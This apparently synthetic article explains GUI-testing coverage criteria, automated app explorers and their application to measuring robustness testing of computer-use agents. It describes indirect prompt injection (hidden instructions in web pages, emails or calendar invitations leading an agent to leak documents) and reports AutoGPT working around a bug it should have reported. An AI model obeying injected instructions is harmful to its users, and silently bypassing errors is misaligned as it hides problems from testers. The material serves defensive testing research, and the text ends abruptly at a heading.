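# Using GUI testing methods to measure how thoroughly computer-use agents have been tested for robustness

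## What is a computer-use agent, and what would it mean to test one thoroughly?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task by operating ordinary software. It reads the screen or the structure of a web page, then clicks, types and takes similar actions. It usually relies on a multimodal language model, which takes in images as well as text. Because the agent works through the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus made for people, it can in principle use any program that a person can.

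That breadth makes such agents hard to test. Researchers mostly report a success rate on a fixed set of tasks, or the share of a fixed set of attacks that worked. Neither number measures how many other screens, pages and messages might have made the agent fail. Software engineers have worked since the 1970s on the similar problem of deciding when a program has been tested enough. Some of their answers are specific to graphical interfaces, and researchers have begun applying these to agents.

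### The agent's loop

Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation for Claude developers uses the example task "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop." The developer's program sends this request to the model with a list of available actions. The model replies with one or more actions, such as a left click at a given pixel position followed by a screenshot. The program performs them on a real or virtual computer and returns the results. The model uses the new screenshot to choose its next actions, and the cycle repeats as it opens a browser, searches for a picture and saves the file. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting an action or the program reaches its limit on rounds.

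Anthropic's list has 17 actions, including dragging, scrolling, typing, waiting and zooming in on small text. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent with nearly the same actions, plus one for ending the task and reporting success or failure, and another for asking the user a question.

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of agents under imperfect conditions, describes the loop mathematically. The computer has a set of possible states *S*. An observation function *O* gives the agent a view of the current state, typically a screenshot. The agent picks an action from a set *A*, and a transition rule *T* determines the new state from the old state and the action. When the agent declares itself finished, or after 15 steps in the paper's experiments, a reward function *R* compares the final state with the goal and returns a number between 0 and 1. The usual benchmark score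 is the average of *R* over all tasks.

A screenshot shows only part of the computer's state. The agent may not see a dropped network connection or a window hidden behind another, and it sees nothing between screenshots. Anthropic also warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. An early mistake of this kind can make every later step go wrong.

### Three ways to fail

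The agent can fail the cat errand even when nothing interferes, for example by saving the picture in the wrong folder or giving up. Ordinary benchmarks measure these failures of competence.

An agent can also go wrong because of a disturbance, which is a change to the interface made without hostile intent. For example, it might click on a chat notification that pops up. Sun and colleagues built nine disturbances, including pop-ups, changes of screen resolution and network errors, and applied each to the 369 desktop tasks in the existing OSWorld benchmark. One small agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, clicked needlessly on pop-ups while the button it needed was in full view. When the network was down, it kept repeating actions that could not work. Disturbances need not be visual. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts a reworded request among the changes that a robust agent should withstand,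 so the agent should treat "end my plan" the same as "cancel my subscription".

The remaining failure is that the agent obeys hostile content. The page with the cat pictures contains an instruction to email the user's documents to a stranger, and the agent follows it. Researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking. The US standards agency NIST describes it as an attacker placing malicious instructions in data that the agent may take in. Anthropic warns developers that text on web pages or in images may override the user's instructions. The company trains its models to resist these attacks and runs classifiers over screenshots to flag suspected injections, but it still advises keeping the agent away from sensitive data.

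A single score cannot measure all three failures. An agent that emails the documents and then saves the cat picture has completed its task, so a success rate counts the run as a pass. A clumsy agent may look safe only because it never reaches the page with the attack on it. Average performance is also more informative for pop-ups than for attacks, because pop-ups appear at whatever rate everyday use produces, whereas an attacker will look for the one placement that works and use it again.

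Sun and colleagues use "adversarial robustness" to mean performance on tasks that are themselves risky, such as illegal acts or leaks of private data. Indirect prompt injection is different because the user's request is harmless and the harm comes from content the agent reads.

### What testers mean by thorough

A test case is an input on which the tester runs the system under test, and a test suite is a collection of test cases. The tester also needs an oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. This is easy for a calculator but harder for the cat errand. A script can confirm that the desktop now holds an image file, but it takes more to establish that the image shows a cat and that the agent did nothing improper on the way. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software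 Testing* explains that an oracle can miss an error by passing a program that did something wrong, or raise a false alarm by failing one that behaved properly. Both mistakes are more likely with agents, because the same request can have many acceptable outcomes. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls correctness for agents "distributional rather than point-valued".

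Testers use an oracle to judge one run and a test adequacy criterion, a rule for when a set of tests is thorough enough, to judge a whole suite. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) formally defines such a criterion in two ways. As a stopping rule, it takes a program *p*, a specification *s* and a test set *t* and returns true or false. As a measurement, it returns a degree of adequacy, *C(p, s, t)* = *r*, with *r* between 0 and 1. Statement coverage, the textbook example, requires every statement in the program to run at least once, so a suite that runs 80 statements out of 100 scores 0.8. In general, coverage is the share of a defined list of items that a suite has reached. The same suite can get a different score if the list changes, for instance from statements to the branches between them.

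In 1975, John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proposed that a good test adequacy criterion should be strong enough that a program which passes an adequate suite has no errors left. Within a year, William Howden showed that no computable criterion meets their conditions, and researchers settled for practical approximations. Zhu and colleagues concede that it remains unclear exactly how satisfying a criterion relates to a program's reliability.

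Definitions also differ on whether the tests have to pass. Zhu and colleagues define the degree of adequacy independently of whether the outputs were right. Pezzè and Young (2007) say a test suite satisfies a criterion only if every test succeeds and at least one test meets each item on the list. The looser definition suits agents better. If an agent falls for one attack in ten, its test suite could never satisfy the strict definition, but its testers would still want to know how much they had tested.

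Security work on AI systems relies heavily on red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and look for inputs that cause harm. The *CAISI Research Blog*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes competitions in which participants devise new attacks against models and their defences. A good red team uses ingenuity to find attacks that no checklist contains. But without a list of attacks to try, a team cannot work out what share it has covered, and it has no obvious stopping point. Zhu and colleagues observed in 1997 that ordinary software testing commonly stopped when the money or time ran out.

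### What a 2% failure rate leaves out

Suppose two teams each do 500 runs to test whether the same email agent obeys hidden instructions. Team A puts every instruction in the body of an email and varies the wording. The agent obeys 10 times. Team B uses 50 different hiding places, such as email bodies, file names, image captions and calendar invitations, with 10 runs for each. The agent again obeys 10 times, in all 10 of the runs that use calendar invitations.

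Both teams report a failure rate of 2%. Team A has found an occasional weakness in one place and knows nothing about the other 49. Team B has found a hiding place, calendar invitations, that worked every time, so the 2% doesn't describe the risk from an attacker who knows about it. Team B's figure also depends on how it divided up its runs. The same agent would have scored at least 50% if half of them had used calendar invitations, and zero if the team had never thought of calendars.

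Something close to this happened in practice. In January 2025, NIST reported that an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor had. When NIST staff and outside red teamers wrote new attacks for the upgraded model, the attack success rate rose dramatically. The model is long out of date, but anyone who reruns last year's attacks on this year's agent could still overestimate its robustness.

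Tests with non-hostile changes have the same weakness. *AgentPerturb* (2026) ran five models on two sets of agent tasks while interfering with the information they received. On APEX-Agents, interference did the most damage in the written procedures, and the most damaging type of change was redundant information. On Toolathlon, it did the most damage in the user's messages, and the most damaging type was missing information. A tester who used only one task set would have been wrong about where and how these models are most vulnerable on the other.

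### Who supplies the clicks

In GUI testing, the app is the system under test. A person, a script or an automatic tool supplies the clicks, and the oracle checks how the app responds. In agent testing, the agent supplies the clicks, and the tester controls the test input, which includes the app, the files and messages in it, events such as a pop-up at step four, and the wording of the request.

*SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing commercial and open-source agents, builds its test cases this way. Each consists of an environment to set up, a prompt for the agent and a description of the expected behaviour. Including the environment in a test case is not new, since Barr and colleagues already counted database contents and device states among the stimuli that a tester can apply to a program.

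It is easy to lose track of which program is being tested. Ahmed and colleagues had AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, test another agent called Open Interpreter by asking it to back up a folder. Open Interpreter returned an error, which was the kind of bug the test was meant to catch, but AutoGPT treated the error as an obstacle and tried to make the backup itself.

Testing agents is also different from testing with agents. *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses agents to look for defects in Android apps. An agent that works around a dead button without reporting it is a bad tester, but the same workaround would count as robustness if the agent were the system under test. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, makes this distinction across the whole field and excludes work whose only contribution is using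 agents to do software engineering.

When the agent is being tested instead of the app, "coverage" has to be redefined. GUI testers measure it against the app's buttons and menus, and the orders in which a user can trigger them. They can work through that list because they choose the clicks. In an agent test, the agent chooses them, and a capable agent on a short task will rightly leave most of the buttons alone. Even full coverage of the buttons would show little about robustness, because a test suite could lead an agent to press every control in a mail program without ever showing it a hostile email.

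The agent's own code is no better as a source. Anthropic publishes a simplified version of the agent loop that is about two dozen lines long. One successful run of the cat errand would execute every statement in that function except the one for reaching the round limit, giving nearly complete statement coverage. But almost everything that could go wrong lies in the model's choices, which are not in that code.

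Huo and colleagues suggest other lists, including patterns of tool use, kinds of prompt, whole sequences of steps, memory states and side effects on the environment. They report that no adequacy standard for agents is widely accepted and that practitioners instead rely on project-by-project judgements. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) takes its list from the connections that developers declare between agents and tools, on the grounds that an overall success rate can hide gaps in what the tests reached.

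Whichever list a tester picks, reaching an item once means less for an agent than for a conventional program, because an agent can pass the same test on one run and fail it on the next. If an agent fails at some item in 10% of runs, a single trial will miss the problem 90% of the time. Ten independent trials will still miss it about 35% of the time. A coverage figure for an agent must therefore be reported with the number of runs per item.

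## How do software testers decide that a graphical interface has been tested enough?

Code coverage measures how many of a program's statements, or branches (the alternative outcomes of each decision in the code), tests have run. In 2001, Memon, Soffa and Pollack explained in *Coverage Criteria for GUI Testing* why these measures do not work well for graphical interfaces. Developers build interfaces from ready-made buttons and menus whose source code the tester may not have. The effect of a click also depends on the clicks before it, so a tester may need to try the same button in many situations, even if the first try ran all the code behind it. And the code does not list the click sequences that users might perform, so testers cannot use it to work out which sequences are untested.

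Memon and colleagues proposed counting events instead. An event is something a user does to an item on the screen, such as clicking Save or typing in a box. Testers can list the events, but there are too many sequences of events to list. If a program had 50 events that a user could perform in any order, it would have over 15 billion sequences of six. They reduce the number by dividing the interface into parts that a tester can examine separately, and by counting only the sequences that the menus and windows appear to allow.

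### Dividing the interface into components

The division relies on modal windows, which block the rest of the program until the user closes them. In Microsoft Word, for example, a user who opens the Language window has to press OK or Cancel before doing anything else. The Replace window is modeless, so the user can keep editing the document while it is open. A component consists of one modal window and any modeless windows that the user can open from it. The program's main window also counts as a component. Events from two components cannot mix unless the user opens or closes a window, so a tester can study each component alone.

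Memon and colleagues then classify events by their effect on the windows. An event can open a modal window, open a modeless window, close a modal window or open a menu. The rest, such as Copy, act on the underlying software. An event's type determines what the user can do next. For example, Copy returns the user to the top-level menus, while an event that opens a modal window limits the user to that window's events until the user closes it.

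### Drawing the graph and measuring coverage

These rules produce an event-flow graph, which for a single component is a 4-tuple ⟨*V*, *E*, *B*, *I*⟩. *V* is the set of events, which are the graph's nodes. *E* is the set of edges, and it contains the pair (*x*, *y*) if a user can perform *y* immediately after *x*. *B* is the set of events available when the component first opens, and *I* is the set of events that open modal windows.

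For example, a tiny text editor might have a File menu with Save and an Edit menu with Copy and Paste. In this example, the user has already selected some text. *V* has five events, *B* consists of File and Edit, and *I* is empty because no event opens another window. The edges are as follows.

| Event | Events that can come next |
|---|---|
| File | File, Edit, Save |
| Edit | File, Edit, Copy, Paste |
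| Save | File, Edit |
| Copy | File, Edit |
| Paste | File, Edit |

The right-hand column has 13 entries, so the graph has 13 edges. Suppose a tester runs two tests:

- Test 1: Edit, Copy, Edit, Paste
- Test 2: File, Save, Edit, Copy

Event coverage requires a suite to perform every event at least once. Test 1 alone performs three of the five events, or 60%, and the two tests together perform all five.

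Event-interaction coverage requires the suite to follow every edge. Test 1 covers Edit→Copy, Copy→Edit and Edit→Paste, which is 3 of 13 edges, or 23%. Test 2 adds File→Save and Save→Edit but repeats Edit→Copy, bringing the total to 5 of 13, or 38%. The eight missing edges include both edges that leave Paste, so neither test would reveal a bug that froze the menus after pasting.

Length-*n* event-sequence coverage requires tests to run every sequence of *n* events that the edges allow. The editor has 41 sequences of length three, and the two tests cover four of them, or about 10%. So the same suite scores 100%, 38% or 10%, depending on the criterion. Memon and colleagues introduced the longer sequences because an event may behave differently depending on which events came before it. They set a maximum length because the number of possible sequences is infinite, and a criterion is useful only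 if a finite suite can satisfy it.

One criterion subsumes another if every suite that satisfies it also satisfies the other. Length-3 coverage subsumes event-interaction coverage, which subsumes event coverage.

### Moving between windows

Users also move between components, and an integration tree records these connections. Each node is a component, with an edge to every component the user can open from it. In WordPad, Microsoft's simple word processor, one branch runs from the main window to Print and then to Properties.

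Invocation coverage requires a test suite to perform every event that opens a modal window. Invocation-termination coverage requires the suite to open each window and immediately close it, using every pair of opening and closing events. WordPad's file-opening window has one opening event and two closing events (the Open button and Cancel), so it contributes two pairs. Inter-component length-*n* coverage requires the suite to perform every sequence of *n* events that starts in one chosen component and ends in another.

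Event coverage subsumes invocation coverage, because opening a window is an event. Invocation-termination coverage also subsumes invocation coverage, and inter-component sequence coverage subsumes both invocation and invocation-termination coverage. But a test suite could follow every edge inside every window without ever opening a window and immediately closing it, because those two events belong to different components.

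### The WordPad study

Memon and colleagues tried the criteria on their own version of WordPad, which had 36 modal windows and 362 events. To count the possible sequences, their algorithm starts with single events and repeatedly extends each sequence by every event that can follow its last event.

They then measured the coverage of a suite of 500 tests. Their planning software had generated the suite from 72 common tasks, such as changing a font or printing on A4 paper. The results for the main window were:

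| Sequence length | Possible sequences | Share covered by the 500 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 88% |
| 2 | 791 | 41% |
| 3 | 14,354 | 11% |
| 4 | 255,720 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 4,490,626 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 78,385,288 | under 0.01% |

Beyond length two, each extra event multiplies the number of possible sequences by about 18. Running 78 million tests on one window is impractical, so Memon and colleagues suggest setting priorities, for example by testing the main window most heavily because every user starts there. The coverage figures can also guide further testing. The suite covered 61% of one group of short sequences leading from the main window into Page Setup, but only 11% of the equivalent group for the file-opening window.

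The suite also had a more systematic gap, because the planner chose only actions that helped complete a task. It never pressed Cancel or opened a window just to close it, so invocation-termination coverage was zero even though invocation coverage was 100%. Real users change their minds, and a suite of agent tests with only tasks to complete could easily have the same gap.

In a separate experiment, the team compared event coverage with statement coverage. They generated every sequence of up to three events for seven of the components, 21,659 sequences in all, and ran them for 30 hours while recording which statements executed. Single events ran almost 92% of the statements, and sequences of two and three events added only about 5%. This was because each event had its own piece of code, called a handler, with few or no branches, so performing an event once ran most of its handler.

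Memon and colleagues concluded that statement coverage can be misleading for GUI testing, because a tester who relied on it might run only short sequences of events. WordPad's Find Next command, for example, becomes available only after six other events: opening the Edit menu, choosing Find, typing text, running the search, closing the window and opening the Edit menu again. A suite of short sequences could run nearly all the program's statements and still miss a bug in Find Next.

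The experiment did not establish whether longer sequences find more faults, and the team left that question for later work. It also did not show that other programs resemble WordPad. In programs whose handlers contain many branches, single events would probably run a smaller share of the code than in WordPad.

### Sequences that cannot run

Of the 21,659 sequences, 4,189 (19.3%) were infeasible, meaning they could not run. Infeasible sequences arise because the event-flow graph records which items a menu contains, but not whether those items are currently greyed out. In the tiny editor, for instance, the graph has an edge from Edit to Paste, but a user with an empty clipboard can't follow it until they have copied something. The WordPad team had tried to reduce the problem by starting every test with some text selected, more text on the clipboard and two files on the disk.

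Infeasible sequences make a coverage score hard to interpret. If 19.3% of the sequences on a list are impossible to run, even a perfect suite will score only 80.7%, and a tester who doesn't know this may spend days trying to cover the rest. *Black-Box Verification for GUI Applications* (2012) removes infeasible sequences as testing finds them, by changing the graph to exclude every sequence that begins in the same way.

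A graph can also leave out events that users can perform. Nguyen and Memon (2014), in *An Observe-Model-Exercise Paradigm to Test Event-Driven Systems with Undetermined Input Spaces*, give the example of Word 2010, where the menus that appear after a user clicks Create depend on whether they chose a blank document or a blog post. An automatic tool that clicks Create only once will miss one set of menus. Their method looks for new events while the tests run, adds them to the graph and generates tests for the new edges, until nothing new appears. It also records a working route to each edge it has followed, so that later tests are less likely to stop at a greyed-out button.

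On eight open-source programs, the method enlarged the space to be tested by 464% on average and found 34 previously undetected faults. If a program's list of items grew by that much, a test suite that covered the whole original list would cover only about 18% of the new one.

### Counting screens, states and code

Researchers have since used many other measures. Coppola and Alégroth (2022), in *A taxonomy of metrics for GUI-based testing research*, reviewed 169 papers published between 1998 and 2021. They found 315 mentions of coverage metrics, which they reduced to 55 distinct metrics at four levels.

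| Level | What the tester counts | Example | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Events, states or paths in a model of the interface | Share of event pairs performed | 134 |
| Code | Parts of the program's code | Share of statements run | 103 |
| Functional | Features tested or problems found | Number of crashes | 46 |
| GUI | Screens or items on them | Share of screens reached | 32 |

The event-flow criteria belong to the model level. Code-level metrics were the most common in research on mobile apps, but papers on web testing mentioned them only once. Coppola and Alégroth suggest that this is partly because web testers cannot see the code running on the server. Anyone who tests an agent on another company's website has the same problem.

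The terminology is inconsistent. Coppola and Alégroth found no definition for 48.3% of the mentions. The term "state coverage" also has different meanings in different papers. Many use it for event coverage because the states in their models represent events.

For Android apps, testers often use activity coverage. An activity is roughly one screen of an app. *Mobile Application Coverage* (Akinotcho, Wei and Rubin, 2025) calculates activity coverage as the number of activities reached divided by the number the app implements. The total is easy to obtain because developers declare activities in a file that comes with the app. However, lists of screens, like lists of sequences, can include infeasible items, because some activities depend on a remote server, a particular device or a feature that the developers have switched off. Two skilled analysts who explored 42 popular apps by hand reached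 an average of only 28.4% of the activities.

A test can also reach a screen without doing much there. *CovAgent* (Minn, Demissie and colleagues, 2026) reached all three activities in a small app called aagtl but ran only 17% of its lines of code. The tool can force a screen open by altering the running app, which may partly explain the difference.

Conversely, tests can run most of an app's code but miss parts of its interface, as happened with WordPad. *Improving Mobile User Interface Testing with Model Driven Monkey Search* (2026) defines interface coverage as the share of an app's interactive elements that the tests exercise. In *Modelling Android applications through static analysis and systematic exploratory testing* (2026), automatically generated tests for one app ran 96.35% of its methods (named blocks of code) but reached only 66.67% interface coverage.

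Counting each screen once makes little sense when a screen's content changes a lot. Android developers can build several sub-screens, called fragments, into a single activity, and some web apps replace most of their content without loading a new page. Coppola and Alégroth consider screen coverage inadequate in both cases. *Towards Comprehensive Mobile Application Testing for User-centric Feature Coverage* (2026) addresses the Android case by reporting activity and fragment coverage separately.

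The choice of measure can also affect how much better one testing tool looks than another. In *GraphDroid*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran their tool and an earlier one, LLMDroid, on 41 Android apps for two hours each. GraphDroid led by 21.2% in code coverage, 30.3% in activity coverage and 50.9% in the number of interface states discovered. The last figure depends on when two screens count as the same state. Cao and colleagues merge screens with a similarity score above 0.95, and a different threshold could change the count.

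### What goes wrong on live websites

The 2001 definition assumes that an interface has a fixed set of events and that an event performed in a given state always has the same effect. Both assumptions fail on live websites, where many computer-use agents work. Memon and colleagues said the definition would need extending for web interfaces with timing constraints, for video players, and for programs whose full state a tester cannot model.

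The available events vary with place and time. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on real websites. They point out that ESPN may show or hide sports on its home page depending on the visitor's location, and that some sites must show cookie banners to visitors in the EU. Testers in Texas and Paris could therefore draw different event-flow graphs of the same site on the same day.

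More than 75 of the tasks contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. An agent cannot book a hotel for a past date, however well it handles the calendar. Websites also get redesigned. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) describes changes in layout, search and the steps needed to complete a task, any of which could make an old graph wrong.

Results on live sites are not deterministic either. Many pages load advertisements and fonts from other companies, so the same page can contain different objects on different visits (*On the Similarity of Web Measurements Under Different Experimental Setups*, 2023).

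Timing is another source of variation. *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests* (2021) examined interface tests that pass on some runs and fail on others. In 45% of them, the inconsistency came from problems with waiting, such as trying to use a button before the page had finished drawing it. An agent that acts on a screenshot of a half-loaded page could make a similar mistake.

Coverage can change from run to run when the interface behaves unpredictably. *Quantifying Flakiness and Minimizing Its Effects on Software Testing*, a University of Maryland dissertation, proposes measuring this variation with entropy, a mathematical measure of unpredictability, and applies it to code coverage, interface state, and other outputs.

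Testers can largely restore both assumptions by using frozen copies of websites. Ishmam and Marino built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different eras of web design, with the same tasks and data in every version. They treat the effect of each action as deterministic, so a tester could draw an event-flow graph for each version. However, frozen sites are less realistic than live ones. Akkil and colleagues note that mock websites offer limited designs and few types of interaction, while saved copies of real sites severely restrict where an agent can go.

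## How do automatic tools explore an app, and where do they get stuck?

Coverage criteria require a list of events or screens, and making one by hand is slow. Google Drive's Android app has 87 activities. Testers therefore use explorers, programs that operate an app by themselves and record what they find. Most of the research is on Android, partly because its code is open source and researchers can examine both the apps and the system they run on.

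*Practical GUI Testing of Android Applications via Model Abstraction and Refinement*, by Gu, Sun and colleagues, describes the loop that automatic testing tools usually follow. The tool starts with an empty map of the app. It reads the current screen as a tree of widgets, such as buttons, text boxes and the containers around them. If the map has no matching state, the tool adds one. It then picks an available action, performs it and records which state comes next. It repeats these steps until time runs out.

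The resulting map has states as nodes and actions as edges, whereas an event-flow graph has events as nodes. A computer-use agent goes through a similar loop, but it has to finish a user's task, while an explorer only has to reach states it has not visited.

### Picking the next action

Android Monkey, which Google includes in its developer tools, sends random taps and swipes to the screen until it reaches the number of events the tester set. It is fast and works on any app, but it doesn't map the app or record what it has already tried. *A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021) reports that Zeng and colleagues ran Monkey on the messaging app WeChat and found that many of its events were redundant and that it ignored where the buttons were. Monkey also can't follow a rule such as "never log out", so a single tap can lock it out of most of an app.

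Model-based explorers record the states they visit and the actions that connect them, then use this model to choose what to do next. They can return to a state that still has untried actions and stop when every known action leads to a state they have already visited. DroidBot builds its model while the app runs and lets testers add their own exploration strategies, according to *CRYLOGGER* (2020). Stoat first builds a model and then uses it to generate further tests.

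Curiosity-driven explorers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. These explorers earn rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. If an action keeps leading to the same screen, its value gradually falls and the explorer tries others. Pan and colleagues applied the idea to Android apps in 2020, and *Automatic Web Testing using Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applied it to websites.

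An explorer that learns still needs a way to describe a screen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Testing of Android Apps* (2021) uses a list of ones and zeros that records the current activity and which widgets are available in it. Two screens with the same activity and the same widgets are therefore treated as the same state, even if they differ in other ways.

### How well random testing did

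*Automated Test Input Generation for Android* (Choudhary, Gorla and Orso, 2015) ran seven tools on 68 apps, ten times per app for an hour at a time. The random tools Monkey and Dynodroid ran more of the apps' code on average than the more sophisticated tools did, although a map of the app ought to help a tool avoid repeating itself. Monkey also triggered the most failures.

Some of this gap reflects the state of the tools at the time. SwiftHand, a model-based tool, crashed on many of the apps, and GUIRipper lost time by repeatedly restarting its exploration. Also, 52 of the 68 apps came from Dynodroid's own evaluation, which may have favoured Dynodroid.

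The testing budget also affects how well Monkey compares with other tools. Choudhary and colleagues gave every tool the same amount of time, which favors Monkey because it can send many events in an hour. It looks much worse when testers count interactions. In *Modelling Android applications through static analysis and systematic exploratory testing*, systematic tests reached higher coverage than Monkey with 345 fewer interactions on average. In *Improving Mobile User Interface Testing with Model Driven Monkey Search*, a version of Monkey guided by a map of the app's code covered every interactive element in at most 19 interactions. Random clicking is therefore a poor choice when every step requires a call to a language model, though it is reasonable when a click takes a fraction of a second.

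Running the tools for longer did not help much either. All of them except GUIRipper reached their maximum coverage within five to ten minutes, so they spent most of the hour repeating what they had already covered. *APEX* (2025) reports that, on 48 apps, Monkey also stopped gaining code coverage well before it had sent its 100,000 events.

Choudhary and colleagues also compared the tools in pairs. Any two tools ran mostly the same lines of code but found mostly different failures. A tester who looked only at coverage would have seen little reason to run a second tool.

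### When are two screens the same?

Every exploration tool that uses a map of the app needs a state abstraction, a rule for deciding when two screens count as the same state. This rule affects both where the tool goes next and the coverage score.

An inbox might contain an invoice, an invitation and a newsletter, each of which opens a different kind of page. The explorer visits the inbox twice, and the app sorts the messages differently the second time.

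- First visit: invoice, invitation, newsletter. The explorer taps row 2 and opens the invitation.
- Second visit: newsletter, invoice, invitation. The explorer taps row 1 and opens the newsletter, goes back, then taps row 3 and opens the invitation again.

The explorer has never opened the invoice. Whether its coverage score reveals this depends on what the rule records about each row.

| What the rule records about a row | Inbox states | Possible actions | Actions tried | Coverage |
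|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Position | 1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Text | 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Position and text | 2 | 6 | 3 | 50% |

If the rule records nothing, the explorer's only action is "tap a row", and it counts the list as explored after one tap. Stoat treats list items this way. The explorer cannot deliberately return to the invitation, because the same action may open any of the three messages.

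If we record only the position, there are three actions, and the explorer has tried them all. But row 1 held the invoice on the first visit and the newsletter on the second, so the explorer gets a perfect score even though it left a message unopened.

If the explorer records both position and text, it can tell the messages apart, but it treats every new order as a new state. Three messages can appear in six orders and ten messages in more than 3.6 million, so the explorer could use its whole budget on the same inbox. Gu and colleagues call this state explosion.

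Text alone works best in this example. It produces one state no matter how the app sorts the messages, and the 67% is correct because one message remains unopened. But it would not work for long in a real inbox, because every incoming email has new text and would create another state. A better rule would group messages by the kind of page they open, but the explorer can't determine that until it has opened them.

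A³E, one of the tools that Choudhary and colleagues tested, uses an even coarser rule. It treats each activity as a single state, so a screen with a disabled button counts as the same state as one with the button enabled. Even a fine rule can miss changes that do not appear on the screen. For example, if an action starts a background service, a model-based explorer may treat the action as having no effect and move on.

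### Changing the rule during the run

Gu and colleagues built an explorer called APE that starts with a coarse rule and makes it finer when the same action in the same state leads to different places. This suggests that the rule has merged things that behave differently. If the finer rule splits one old state into more than eight new ones (the default limit), APE returns to the previous rule.

In the inbox, APE might begin with the single action "tap a row". After that action has opened both an invitation and a newsletter, APE might start recording each row's position. That works until the app re-sorts the messages and row 1 opens something else. APE might then record position and text together, but undo that change when the number of states grows too fast. It could then try text alone. Gu and colleagues work through these steps with a list of files in Google Drive.

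APE can detect a contradiction only after repeating an action, so it may keep a bad rule for some time. It also makes its rule finer when one action stands for more than three widgets on a screen, which catches some problems earlier.

The team ran APE and three other tools on 15 widely used apps, with five runs per app. APE reached 39% of an app's activities on average. Sapienz, which uses evolutionary search, reached 31%, Monkey 29% and Stoat 22%. Stoat's average covers only 12 apps because Stoat made the other three stop responding. APE also found 62 distinct crashes, against 44 for Monkey, 40 for Sapienz and 31 for Stoat.

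Random testing beat one of the model-based tools, and APE is built on Monkey. APE's lead was smaller in code coverage, where it ran 28% of the apps' methods and the others ran 23% to 25%.

Stoat's 22% comes only from its model-building stage. In its second stage, Stoat can open activities directly without going through the interface, and Gu and colleagues note that this can bring activity coverage to 100% on an emulated phone. An activity-coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless testers also report how the tool reached each screen.

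Some tools keep two levels of description of each page. *WebTestPilot* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an empty shopping cart and a full one the same page label but stores both versions in a history. It can then recognise that it is back at the cart and check that the subtotal has risen by the price of the new item.

None of these rules was designed for testing agents. Two emails with the same layout may count as one state because they have the same buttons, even if one contains instructions from an attacker. Merging them makes sense when testing the mail app, but it would hide the most important difference between them when testing an agent.

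### The 30% ceiling

On large commercial apps, explorers tend to reach no more than about 30% of the activities. Akinotcho and colleagues studied 103 such apps and identified ten reasons, which Minn and colleagues list. Some activities have no entry point, and others need a remote server or a particular device. An activity may also open only in a certain location, after an error, after a certain pattern of use, or from somewhere other than the app's main screen.

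A better way of picking actions cannot remove most of these obstacles. In the 2015 comparison, for example, every tool ran less than 5% of the code in the email app K-9 Mail, because the app needs a valid account and none could supply one. Eleven years later, Minn and colleagues found that APE reached only 6% of K-9 Mail's activities.

Testers can set up the account themselves, but an explorer with a working account can do damage. Choudhary and colleagues warned that none of the tools they studied blocked disruptive actions such as sending real emails.

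Minn and colleagues designed CovAgent to get past the missing conditions by altering the app while it runs. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary explorer, such as APE, runs first. CovAgent lists the activities it did not reach.
2. A language-model agent reads the app's decompiled code. It looks at what each missing activity checks when it starts and at the code that normally opens it, and then works out which conditions are unmet.
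3. Another agent writes a script that changes the app's functions in memory so that those checks pass.
4. A separate program tries the script on an emulated phone and returns any error messages. The agent gets up to five attempts.
5. The explorer runs again. Pop-ups now offer it buttons that lead to the missing activities, usually from the screens that would normally open them.

One activity in Samsung's Smart Switch app, for example, closes immediately if the phone has no SD card. A script can make the app behave as if a card were present. In the McDonald's Canada app, CovAgent opened screens that normally appear only after a customer has ordered and paid.

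On 11 apps from the earlier study, CovAgent raised APE's average activity coverage from 17.7% to 49.5%. With Fastbot, another explorer, the average rose from 16.0% to 34.6%. LLMDroid, which uses a language model to guide Fastbot without altering the app, reached only 17.2%. This suggests that unmet conditions were a bigger obstacle than poorly chosen actions.

The gains were uneven. With APE, coverage of the WordPress app rose from 3% to 47%, but Wikipedia stayed at 67% and Pluto at 77%. Minn and colleagues also tested 16 smaller apps, where APE's average rose from 60.3% to 86.9%. They excluded nine small apps for which CovAgent could not produce a working script, so the 86.9% average is somewhat inflated.

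A screen may also behave differently when a tool forces it open than when a user reaches it normally. If the order-tracking screen opens without an order, it may crash in a way that a real customer might never encounter. CovAgent's coverage gains show that a tool can open more of an app, but testers still need to check whether each failure it finds also occurs in normal use.

### Loops

An explorer can also get stuck when the button it needs is on the screen. In two of the smaller apps, CovAgent repeatedly showed Fastbot a pop-up with buttons for new activities and a Cancel button. Fastbot pressed Cancel every time and returned to activities it had already visited, while APE used the other buttons. Minn and colleagues attributed the difference to how the two explorers work but did not investigate further.

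State abstraction, the rule for deciding which screens count as the same, can also create loops. If the rule is very fine, a clock or a changing advertisement makes the same screen look new on every visit, so a curiosity-driven explorer could keep collecting rewards without reaching any new screens. If the rule is very coarse, an explorer may repeatedly try to reach a screen with an action that usually opens a different one. APE limits these repeated attempts by temporarily removing a destination from its map when it cannot repeat the route there, and restoring it if a random action reaches it.

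### Starting from a deep state

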